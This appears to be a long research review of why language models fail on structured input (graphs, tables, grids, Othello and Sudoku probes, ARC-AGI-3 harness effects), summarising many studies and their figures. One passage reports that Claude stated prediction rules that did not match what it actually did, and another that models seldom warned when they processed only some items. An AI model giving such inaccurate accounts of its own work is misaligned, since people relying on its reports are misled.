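*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a different design with d layers can decide connectivity in graphs of up to 2^((d − 20)/2) nodes, which is 1,024 nodes for 40 layers. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) shows that if the number of layers is fixed, the network's width (the length of the lists of numbers inside it) must grow in proportion to the number of nodes, at least for graphs with many edges.

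As with multiplication, a network may not learn a method that it could carry out. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate 10-node chains, although no path was longer than 9 hops. In the simplified version, the researchers traced such failures to a shortcut that treats two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. Training only on graphs within the network's range led the network to learn the correct method.

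That shortcut doesn't depend on the node numbers, so a network can be invariant to them and still be wrong. Vajda's results also suggest that the ordinary Llama model didn't fail at four hops because of its depth. The graph-aware version has the same number of layers and scored 98.0%, while the ordinary one scored 8.5%.

Hop count is hard to use as a structural feature. The question sometimes states it, as in Vajda's test, but in a shortest-path problem such as a maze, it is part of the answer. Its effect also depends on whether the model can write out each step, which none of these theoretical limits account for.

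### Finding a route on the metro

Routes through transport networks take many hops and have few shortcuts, because most stations have only two neighbours. *MapTab* (2026) asks for the metro route with the fewest stops and gives the model a picture of the map and a table of connections. One of its example routes, from Summerhill to Woodbine in Toronto, takes 11 hops and one change of line. The prompt asks for the route without an explanation.

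A model with graph tools can use a program to follow the connections. In an example from *GDS Agent for Graph Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), someone asks which two stations on the London network are furthest apart. The model calls a program that computes the shortest paths between all pairs of stations, so neither edge order nor hop count should affect its accuracy. The model still has to decide what "furthest" means, and it chooses the number of stops, ignoring travel time and changes of line. Given the same tools, some models used them better than others.

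## Whether the structure is lost in reading, storing or using it

Suppose a model reads the stockroom table and gives the wrong stock figure for hinges. It may have failed to work out from the text that "15" is in the Stock column. It may have worked this out but stored only an imprecise version, such as "column 2 or 3". Or its activations may have contained the right column, but the model answered without using it, for example by guessing a typical stock figure.

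Failures in reading, storing and using structure need different predictors. If models lose relations while reading, distances and column counts in the input should predict the errors, and a better notation should prevent them. If models store a relation but don't use it, the errors may depend more on what the answer requires than on how the input looks.

Researchers can test whether the structure is lost in reading by presenting the same content in a form that shows the layout, such as a picture. To tell whether it is lost in storage or in use, they have to examine the model's activations and then change them.

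### Matrices as text and as pictures

Lo and colleagues compared text input with picture input. Their text model was GLM-4-9B, and their picture model was Glyph, which connects GLM to a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model. They trained both models on three tasks. Both models answered in text, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

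One task was transposing a matrix. Another was Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The third was LU decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of two others, one with zeros above the diagonal and one with zeros below it:

```
2 3     1 0     2 3
4 7  =  2 1  ×  0 1
```

The 2 in the middle matrix is the number of times to subtract the first row from the second to turn the 4 into 0. Larger matrices need a series of such steps, each using the results of earlier ones.

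These are results for models trained and tested on a single size:

| Task | Size | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | 12 by 12 | 92.7% | over 90% |
| Transpose | 20 by 20 | 0.8% | 90.8% |
| Game of Life | 4 by 4 | 86.5% | over 99.7% |
| Game of Life | 8 by 8 | 46.6% | over 99.7% |
| LU decomposition | 3 by 3 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| LU decomposition | 4 by 4 | 89.4% | 92.8% |

The larger number of entries explains little of the drop in transposing. If the text model had made independent errors at the same rate per entry at both sizes, its accuracy at 20 by 20 would have been

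0.927^(400/144) = 81%

and it was 0.8%. For the Game of Life, the same calculation predicts 0.865^(64/16) = 56% on the larger grid. The text model scored 46.6%, so the number of squares accounts for most of that decline. It doesn't explain why the picture model did better at both sizes.

The text model's transposing errors were concentrated in the lower right of the answer, the part it wrote last. Losing track of position in a long answer would produce the same pattern. But the picture model wrote equally long answers and made few errors in that corner, so answer length can't be the whole cause.

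### A picture without the layout

Besides layout, the two models differ in that the picture model has an extra network with its own training and doesn't receive the numbers as text tokens. Lo and colleagues therefore made a second kind of picture for the transposing task, which showed the matrix as running text, with its brackets and commas, wrapped at the edge of the image. The ordinary pictures gave the best results at every size, plain text came second, and the pictures of running text came last.

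This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both kinds of picture contain the same numbers in the same font and go through the same kind of network. It shows that pictures don't help just because they are pictures. However, the string wraps wherever the line is full, so numbers from different columns end up underneath each other. This gives the disrupted pictures a false layout, rather than no layout as in plain text, and some of the loss may come from misleading alignments. Much stronger models had similar trouble with tables whose columns were shifted.

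The results for LU decomposition are harder to interpret. When Lo and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 matrices, the picture model scored 98.8%, 93.5% and 69.2% on the three sizes, while the text model scored 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.4%. They treat this as the clearest sign in the task that presentation matters.

A failed training run seems a more likely explanation for the collapse. The same text model scored 99.8% on 3 by 3 matrices when trained on that size alone, and those matrices look the same in the text whatever else is in the training set. Mixing sizes lowered scores far less in transposing, where the text model scored between 57.4% and 88.6% on the sizes it was trained on. LU decomposition was also the only task that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its final answers are correct. Repeating the run from different random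 starts would show whether the collapse was an accident.

Another LU result doesn't depend on that run. After training on 3 by 3 matrices, the text model solved 15.3% of 4 by 4 matrices and the picture model 88.4%. After training on 4 by 4 matrices, the text model solved 61.5% of 5 by 5 matrices and the picture model 69.0%. The advantage of pictures on an unfamiliar size varied greatly with the size used in training.

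In a smaller check with two Qwen models, the picture model transposed matrices more accurately than the text model, as in the main result. The text model's accuracy fell from 97.3% at 4 by 4 to 34.0% at 6 by 6 and 0% at 8 by 8, while the picture model's stayed at 97.6% or higher. The size of the gap means little because only the picture model had been trained to follow instructions. The check also shows that models fail at different matrix sizes, since GLM still transposed most 12 by 12 matrices from text.

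### When pictures are worse

A model may be unable to read a layout even when the input preserves it. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, made 15 grids of 15 by 15 squares and showed three models two pictures of each. One picture had a dot for every empty square and a # for every filled one, and the other had white and black squares. The models had to copy the grid as text. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of filled squares a model found with the share of squares it marked as filled that were correct.

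| Model | Characters | Plain squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

The two pictures have the same layout, so the gaps of 34 to 54 points must come from what fills the squares. On average, 60 of the 225 squares were filled, so calling every square empty would have been right about 73% of the time, and no model did better than that with plain squares.

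On three of the grids, Levental also printed a 0 or 1 inside each square. Claude's score rose to 79.6 and Gemini's to 85.7, but ChatGPT reached only 51.1. Fifteen grids are a small sample, and both conditions used pictures, so the study doesn't compare pictures with ordinary text input. The result helps explain why pictures worked so well for Lo and colleagues, whose images had a number in every cell, even in the Game of Life, though their models had also trained on the task.

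In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) compared picture and text input on ARC puzzles. They split each puzzle into two steps, finding the rule and applying it. To test the first step, they showed the model the examples as text or as coloured pictures, and had it apply its rule to text in both cases. To test the second, they kept the rule found from pictures and changed only how they showed the grids when the model applied it.

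| Model | Find the rule: text | Find the rule: picture | Apply the rule: text | Apply the rule: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Pictures raised scores by about 3 points when the model had to find the rule and lowered them by 7 to 20 points when it had to apply the rule. Zhang and colleagues found that models shown a picture of a 20 by 20 grid often confused a square with its neighbours. The rotated ARC tasks showed that a model can miss a vertical object when it reads the grid as text. These results suggest that a picture can help a model recognise the object but still leave its exact position unclear.

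Much stronger models also fail to copy large coloured grids. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write a picture of a three-colour grid as a matrix with one number per colour. The study shares three authors with the work on serialization friction.

| Grid | GPT-5.2: whole grid | GPT-5.2: cells | Gemini 3 Pro: whole grid | Gemini 3 Pro: cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
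| 9 by 9 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 12 by 12 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 by 20 | 0.0% | 64.4% | 47.3% | 84.3% |
| 32 by 32 | 0.0% | 34.1% | 0.0% | 35.0% |

Guessing would get a third of the cells right, so at 32 by 32 both models were close to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy collapsed between 12 by 12 and 20 by 20, the same range where GLM could no longer transpose matrices from text. Such a collapse also happens when the input is two-dimensional, so it is not by itself evidence of serialization friction. In both experiments, the model had to write out a long grid cell by cell.

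### What a probe can and cannot show

All these experiments judge a model by its answers. To find out what a model has stored, researchers commonly use a linear probe. They run the model on many inputs, record its activations x₁, x₂, … at some layer, and train a set of weights so that the sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

is positive when some fact is true of the input and negative when it is false. The fact might be "this square holds a black disc". If the probe is right on inputs it hasn't seen, the fact is present in the activations in a simple form.

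A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the fact, because the information may be a by-product that affects nothing later. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a stricter standard from recent philosophical work, under which an internal feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour and helps explain the model's success. Researchers test for this by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts coexist in the same model, so a model could store the correct column and still answer from a shortcut.

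A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing either, because the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The board game Othello provides an example.

### Othello boards from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over discs that they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on lists of moves. Each square a player could choose had its own symbol, and the symbols didn't show which squares were next to each other. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that in this study, probes with an extra layer misjudged the contents of a square 1.7% of the time, while linear probes did little better than chance.

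The same flexible probes had an error rate of 26.2% on a network with random weights. This baseline is useful because even an untrained network carries traces of the moves, from which a probe can learn a good deal about the board.

Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work too if they ask whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, with errors below 10%. A little algebra shows why the wording matters. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc is black when t and m are equal. A linear probe that reads these two numbers computes

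at + bm + c

for some weights a, b and c. The two cases with a black disc have scores of a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two cases with a white disc have scores of a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. No choice of weights can make both of the first pair positive and both of the second pair negative. The activations may thus contain all the information about colour while a linear probe for colour fails.

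Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of model on Othello and looked for a mapping to align one model's activations with another's. They avoided probes because probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how information is arranged as a whole. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models was usually between 70% and 97%. In their examples, the squares that the models represented most similarly were next to each other on the board.

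They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes. It is less specific, though, because two models could also align if both tracked something simpler, such as the number of moves played. The aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted an illegal next move 24% to 38% of the time on the computer-generated games. After training on the full set of generated games, the rate fell below 0.1%.

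A network trained on Othello games can recover the two-dimensional board from move sequences that never describe it. But every training game used the same board, while a language model has to work out the shape of each new table from a single prompt.

A network can also predict well without storing a layout that researchers can find. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), small transformers learned to predict the moves of a random walk on a grid. Their activations contained explicit coordinates right after the first attention step. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, predicted equally well but had no separate stage with such coordinates.

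### Sudoku: storing the rules instead of the squares

A model may store a board differently from the way people see it. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions of Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, each row, column and 3 by 3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

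Linear probes for the digit in each square were right only about 80% of the time. Other probes, for which digits could still go in an empty square, were right every time in the middle layers, and so were probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit. The model had therefore not necessarily lost the digits that the first probes got wrong.

The rules of the puzzle explain the difference. For a given square and digit, let R, C and B be 1 if the digit is already in the square's row, column or box, and 0 otherwise. The digit can go in an empty square exactly when

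R + C + B = 0

which a linear probe can check. The three numbers don't reveal what is in the square, however. Suppose there are 5s in row 1, column 7, in row 4, column 3, and in row 2, column 2. Then the row, column and box of the square in row 1, column 3 all contain a 5, but that square doesn't. Information about rows, columns and boxes is enough to choose legal moves but not to draw the board.

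Kniazev and Fijalkow then tested whether the model uses this information. They took 300 boards on which the model was about to place a digit and edited its activations to represent that digit as already present in the row, column and box. Edits at the third layer or later changed the model's first choice about 99% of the time. After edits at the third or fourth layer, the new choice was still a legal placement in about three quarters of cases. The probes had therefore detected information that the model uses to choose its moves.

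The study also shows that the model stores information and uses it in separate steps. When only one digit could go in a square, the model almost always ranked that digit first for the square before the final step of its last layer. A small set of neurons then raised the score of the whole square, which led the model to fill it in. On boards with two such squares, Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled the neurons for the square that the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct placement fell by 59 percentage points, and most of that probability moved to the other square. The earlier layers still favoured the right digit.

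This experiment gives strong evidence about storage and use but little about reading. Each move in the training data includes its row and column, as in "R3C5=9", so the model never has to count squares to locate a digit. The experiment also used only one small network and one kind of puzzle.

### Counting positions in ordinary text

General language models do have to count. A study of line breaks by Gurnee and colleagues, published by Anthropic in October 2025, traced such a count from reading to use. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count of characters by adding up token lengths, and it also tracks the width of earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention combines the two to estimate how much room is left. If lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 36, the word "hinges" will not fit, and the model should start a new line. Changing the count moved the line break,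 so the model does use it.

A column number in a table may be harder to store. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar internal counts of bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three small models. They found the same neat pattern when the model could get the quantity directly from the local tokens. When it had to combine information from different places in the text, the patterns were more complicated or incoherent. A model generally has to do this to find a column number, because it has to count separators back to the start of the row. A messy pattern may still contain the number, as the Othello probes showed, but it could explain why small models find the right row and then pick the wrong column.

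Earlier work found evidence that models extract some structure from database descriptions. In *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models*, Shao and Nakashole (2024) studied how Google's T5 turns questions into database queries. They found that T5 imitates steps from human-designed systems, such as matching words in the question to the relevant tables and columns.

### Attention maps of graphs

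For graphs, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SLASH the Sink*, argue that models store the structure and then fail to use it. They looked at attention maps, which show how much attention each token pays to every earlier one, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The prompts listed edges by their first node:

```
(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)
```

In some middle layers, tokens in the second pair attended to the first pair, which also starts with 0, while the third pair started a new block. These blocks form a sawtooth pattern on the attention map. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models rebuild the graph internally.

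The pattern doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers had already grouped the edges in the text, so attention to nearby tokens would produce part of the same pattern. The blocks also don't show whether a model connects the 3 in the second pair with the 3 in the third, which it must do to follow a path from node 0 to node 2.

The researchers attribute the failures to the attention sink, the tendency of models to put a large share of their attention on the first token. Attention shares add up to 1, so little remains for the edges. Their method multiplies the first token's share by a factor below 1 and distributes the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their existing shares. If the first token has a share of 0.8 and the factor is 0.5, its share falls to 0.4 and the combined share of the other tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers choose the factor for each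 model and task using a small set of practice problems, and the model doesn't need retraining.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the graph have a loop? | 66.0% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Are two nodes connected? | 73.0% | 79.7% | 53.7% | 85.8% |
| Is the graph bipartite? | 23.5% | 54.7% | 17.7% | 57.0% |
| Find a shortest path | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

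Changing the attention also improved accuracy when the edges were not grouped. For Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy at detecting loops in ungrouped lists from 31.5% to 84.3%, while grouping the edges without changing the attention raised it only to 38.0%. At face value, this means the model could read the edges in either order and its main difficulty was using them.

But the first three tasks are yes-or-no questions, on which a coin toss would score about 50%. A model that scores 17.7% is probably failing to give a usable answer much of the time, and some of the gain may come from fixing that. Neither model improved at finding a shortest path, where guessing "yes" doesn't help. On one test about molecules, three models scored exactly 93.2%, which suggests they gave the same answer to every question.

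One result also counts against the proposed mechanism. When Liu and colleagues changed only the parts of the attention layers that showed the saw-tooth pattern, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting loops fell from 39.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy improved only when they changed every part of those layers. If the saw-tooth parts held the missing structure, strengthening them alone should have helped. Changing attention does improve some answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does so by giving the model access to a stored graph.

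### What the vision encoder keeps

Grid2Matrix gives firmer evidence that information can be present in a model but missing from its answers. Zhang and colleagues took the vision encoders out of two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and trained a small probe on their output. The probe had a hidden layer, which made it slightly more flexible than a linear probe. It identified every cell of the 32 by 32 grids correctly for both encoders. The complete models got only about 35% of cells right even on 12 by 12 grids, which is close to guessing.

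The information must therefore get lost after the encoder, but the failure could still be one of storage or use. Both models compress the encoder's output before the language model receives it, and the probe reads that output before compression. Qwen3-VL compresses it by merging each block of four neighbouring patches, the small squares into which the encoder divides a picture. Each cell in a 12 by 12 grid is more than two patches wide, so merging seems unlikely to blur the cells enough to explain near-chance scores.

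The probe also had an easier task than the model. It had trained on 8,000 grids, and it classified each cell separately instead of writing 144 numbers in order. The complete models became less accurate towards the right and bottom of the grid, as one would expect if they lost track of their position while writing.

How the cells of a picture lined up with the encoder's patches did predict what the encoder kept. The patches form a 32 by 32 grid, so in a picture with 32 by 32 cells, each cell fills exactly one patch. Cells inside a patch were easier to recover than cells that crossed its edges. A grid with slightly more cells could therefore give better results than one with fewer, and 65 by 65 grids did better than 64 by 64. A similar mismatch occurs in text when token boundaries don't line up with the cells of a table.

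When the grids had ten colours instead of three, the probe's accuracy on Qwen's encoder fell from 72.3% to 54.4% on 48 by 48 grids. But on 6 by 6 grids, the share of cells the complete Qwen model got right rose from 69.6% to 82.2%, even though guessing had become much harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can track its position more easily when neighbouring cells look different. If so, someone who predicted failures from how hard a picture is to encode would expect more errors on the colourful grids, where this model made fewer.

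## Failures with causes other than layout

A model can read every cell of a table correctly and still answer wrongly because it combines the cells incorrectly. The width of a table could therefore predict failure even when layout is not the cause. To separate layout from other causes, researchers can keep the notation fixed and vary something else, such as the number of relevant columns, the number of items, or what the model retains from earlier steps.

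### Predicting a label from a row of numbers

Suppose the stockroom table listed each item's weight, price and weekly orders, along with a label showing whether it sold out last month. Decades-old statistical methods predict such labels well for new items, but language models predict them badly. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five explanations for the models' failure.

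Claude Opus 4.6 received the labelled rows and the new rows as CSV text in a single message. It could write out an analysis before its predictions, but it had no tools. Eight standard methods received the same rows, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar labelled row.

The researchers scored Claude on a scale where 0 means no better than always choosing the most common label, and 1 means as good as the best standard method:

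score = (accuracy − accuracy of the most common label) / (accuracy of the best method − accuracy of the most common label)

If the most common label is right 60% of the time and the best method 90%, an accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5.

| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that overlap | Moved the groups apart in five steps | Improved less than any other method |
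| Flattened format | Added the correct labels as one more column | Copied them almost without error |
| Long numbers | Rounded to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| Too many rows to label at once | Asked for all, half or a quarter of the rows per message | No change |
| Number of columns | Rewrote the same data with fewer or more columns | Got worse as columns were added |

In the copying test, where one column contained the answers, Claude found that column among as many as 60 and copied it, and extra columns didn't make it less accurate. This matters most for serialization, because Claude should have failed the test if row-by-row text hid the columns from it.

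When the groups no longer overlapped at all, Claude got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy. Every standard method succeeded on the same problems, so noisy data can't explain Claude's failures.

### Data that Claude may have known already

Many small data sets appear in textbooks and online tutorials with their labels, so a model could recall the answers instead of working them out. To check for this, Garnelo and Czarnecki withheld every row with a particular label and asked for the labels of those rows. All eight standard methods scored zero, because they learn only from the rows they receive and had never seen the missing label.

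Claude filled in almost all the missing labels correctly for two famous data sets, on irises and breast tumours, and many of them for data sets on wine and banknotes. The researchers dropped these four sets and four others on which no standard method beat guessing, leaving 11 of the original 19.

The check doesn't prove memorization, because a model could notice that the new rows look unlike all the labelled ones and guess that they belong to the missing group. Dropping the data was still the cautious choice. The breast tumour set has 30 columns, so keeping it might have made Claude look better at wide tables than it is.

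### Mixing the columns at random

To avoid comparing tables on different subjects, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which rewrites one data set with any number of columns. Each new column is a sum of the old ones with random weights:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

If an item weighs 2, costs 5 and has 10 orders a week, the weights 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.6 + 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.6. Every row uses the same weights, and a second new column uses another set.

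The researchers made versions with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, up to the original number. Versions with more columns keep more information, so a method that can combine columns should do at least as well on them as on versions with fewer.

All eight standard methods did. Claude's score fell by about 0.009 for each added column. On most of the data sets with about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better than always choosing the most common label.

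A second version of the test used 20 artificial problems in which each row was a point with two coordinates. The researchers rewrote the points with 4 to 64 columns, each a mixture of those two coordinates. Almost any two columns were enough to locate a point, so a model that ignored the rest would have faced nearly the original problem. Claude still got rapidly worse as columns were added, while the standard methods stayed level or improved.

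Prompt length is an unlikely explanation, even though more columns make the prompt longer. Rounding the numbers to one decimal place didn't help, although it shortens the prompt without removing a column. The copying test also used prompts of up to 63,000 tokens.

A more serious complication is that random mixing leaves only a fraction of the answer in each column. In an ordinary table, one column may be almost enough to determine the answer, as weekly orders might be for the stockroom. The experiment therefore shows that Claude has trouble combining many columns, which isn't the same as having trouble with tables that have many columns. Finding out how many columns matter, unlike counting them, requires solving at least part of the problem.

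### How Claude made its predictions

In two dimensions, Claude behaved much like the nearest-neighbour method. It labelled 400 points on a grid for each artificial problem and agreed with nearest neighbours on 91% of the points.

On the real data, they compared Claude's predictions with those of 252 versions of standard methods. The closest version agreed with Claude only 64.8% of the time. They then tested whether Claude used an ordinary method but guessed more often as the number of columns grew. Adding such guesses to the standard methods raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. What goes wrong inside the model is still unknown.

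Claude's explanations don't establish why it fails. When Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for its rule on each of the 20 artificial problems, the rule it gave didn't match the data in 14. In 4 of those 14, its predictions were still largely right, so it can't have been following the rule it gave.

Nearly all of these results come from one model. The researchers also tested a large Qwen model, but only on the problems with two coordinates. Both researchers have a stake in the conclusion because they developed Nexus, a model built for tables.

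### Two different reasons to fear wide tables

Claude's success at copying seems to contradict the lookup experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which small models almost never found the right column out of 64 in row-major text. Claude Opus 4.6 is a far stronger model, which surely explains part of the difference.

Copying is also easier than lookup because the answers are in the same column of every row, and more than a hundred labelled rows usually show which column that is. The labels are small whole numbers, which often stand out among long decimals. In the lookup task, the model had to match one column name to one of 64 similar values in a single row.

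Garnelo and Czarnecki reject the flattened format as a cause of Claude's failure, which goes slightly beyond what their test supports. The test shows that Claude can access a single column. They didn't give Claude the same prediction problem in both row-major and column-major order, so the format might still make it harder for Claude to combine 30 columns, though their results give no evidence that it does.

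A rule such as "expect mistakes on wide tables" would correctly predict failures in both experiments, but those failures have different causes and different remedies. The small models did much better when the widest tables were written column by column. For Claude's prediction task, the obvious remedy is to run logistic regression with a few lines of code. A forecast based on width doesn't show which remedy to try.

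### How many items, or how much text?

Large tables and grids also contain more items. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) examined whether the number of items or the length of the text reduces performance more. In eight tasks, they gave 16 models lists of items that are easy to judge individually, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Most tasks used lists of 2 to 2,000 items.

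The researchers kept only items that every model had judged correctly on its own, so hard items can't explain the failures. Every model's success rate still dropped noticeably above 200 items, and at 2,000 items no model gave the right total more than 20% of the time. The average success rate over all list lengths ranged from 37.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 81.8% for GPT-5.

To separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues added the same irrelevant sentences to each item. This raised the average from 136 to 326 tokens per item, but the success rate for a given number of items hardly changed. They also compared lists of the longest items with lists of the shortest. With the number of items fixed, the correlation between length and success was close to zero (−0.05 to 0.12).

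Across all the lists, success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with length (−0.37). This comparison is weaker evidence, because length and the number of items rise together and the tasks have items of very different lengths.

These results don't show that length is harmless. Du and colleagues found that filler alone lowered accuracy in older models. Chen and colleagues labeled the filler in their padding test as irrelevant, which made it easy to ignore, and they ran the test only on the 12 cheaper models.

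Exact totals, like large grids, are easy to get wrong because one misjudged item can spoil the whole answer. The model also has to add up the results, and some models judged every item correctly but reported the wrong total.

That helps explain why Claude did no better at prediction when it had fewer rows to label. Its longest lists had only about 138 rows, and each row counted separately, so a mistake on one row didn't affect the others.

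The number of items is a simple structural feature. Doubling the sides of a square grid quadruples the number of squares, so a predictor based on grid size may succeed only because grid size reflects that number. The number of items can't explain the reversal Ma and colleagues found between tall and wide tables, because those tables all had the same number of cells.

The models rarely gave a warning. In 171 of 4,620 runs, a model judged only some of the items, and its output suggested working in batches in only 27 of those runs. GPT-5 Nano accounted for 19 of the 27.

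### Games that reach the model as text

ARC-AGI-3 looks like a likely place to find failures caused by layout. It is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs the earlier ARC puzzles. Each frame is a grid of up to 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all the games.

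The score rewards solving a level in few actions. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the formula. If a typical person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level's score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a model can't score above 100% on any game.

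ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the semi-private set, whose games are not public.

The model receives the frames as text, with about one token per character. In a full-sized frame, the square directly below another therefore comes at least 64 tokens after it. Relational locality would have correctly predicted low scores, but later experiments suggest that much of the failure had a different cause.

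### What the model was allowed to remember

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to the official harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The model reasons privately before each action, and the harness then discarded that reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn.

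The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full frame has 4,096 squares, so the history could hold at most 42 full frames, and fewer with separators between the squares. In a game that takes hundreds of actions, the harness would delete most of what the model had seen.

OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's reasoning and another to replace deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

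This explanation came from the company whose product had scored low, but critics of such adjustments largely accepted the settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses made specially for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them.

A more elaborate harness raised the score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. Games that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher reasoning setting and the better result counted, which raised that figure. The model also had to turn each grid into objects and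 relations, so the harness changed more than memory.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC Prize then tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model writes notes for itself and carries them forward. The other, called the provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had done. These are the results on the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

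| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to 80 points at "low". The provider adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

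Effort made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Perhaps a model that has lost its earlier conclusions needs a lot of reasoning to recover them, while one that still has them can act without it. Oddly, the "none" effort setting beat "low" in the standard harness, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

The last row is the most useful for the question of layout. If "none" switches private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to keep, and the 61-point gap must come mostly from how the harness handled the history. In that case, GPT-6 Astra could also read grids of this size well enough to play almost perfectly without much reasoning about each frame. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

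### Notes, parsers and solvers

In its notes on the grids, GPT-6 Astra wrote down objects, positions and plans in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. One note reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what the player is carrying, and the direction the player is facing. Another lists the coordinates of the controls that rotate or lengthen parts of a mechanism.

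These notes make implicit relations explicit. Once the model has written down the player's position, it no longer has to count through rows of text to find the player. In 2023, GPT-4 needed a separate program to list the objects in ARC puzzles before it could handle vertical ones, whereas GPT-6 Astra wrote its own lists.

ARC Prize also ran the model in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code in an isolated sandbox. For each game, the model built tools, including parsers that turn a frame's text into data, models of the game's state, and programs that search for a winning sequence of moves.

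In a maze game with guards, it began with a program called maze_solver.py. It then added one program for the combat rules, another for moving guards, and a fourth to check its predictions against the actual frames.

A parser removes the problem of distance. When a program has stored the frame as a grid, it finds the square below row r and column c by looking up

```
grid[r + 1][c]
```

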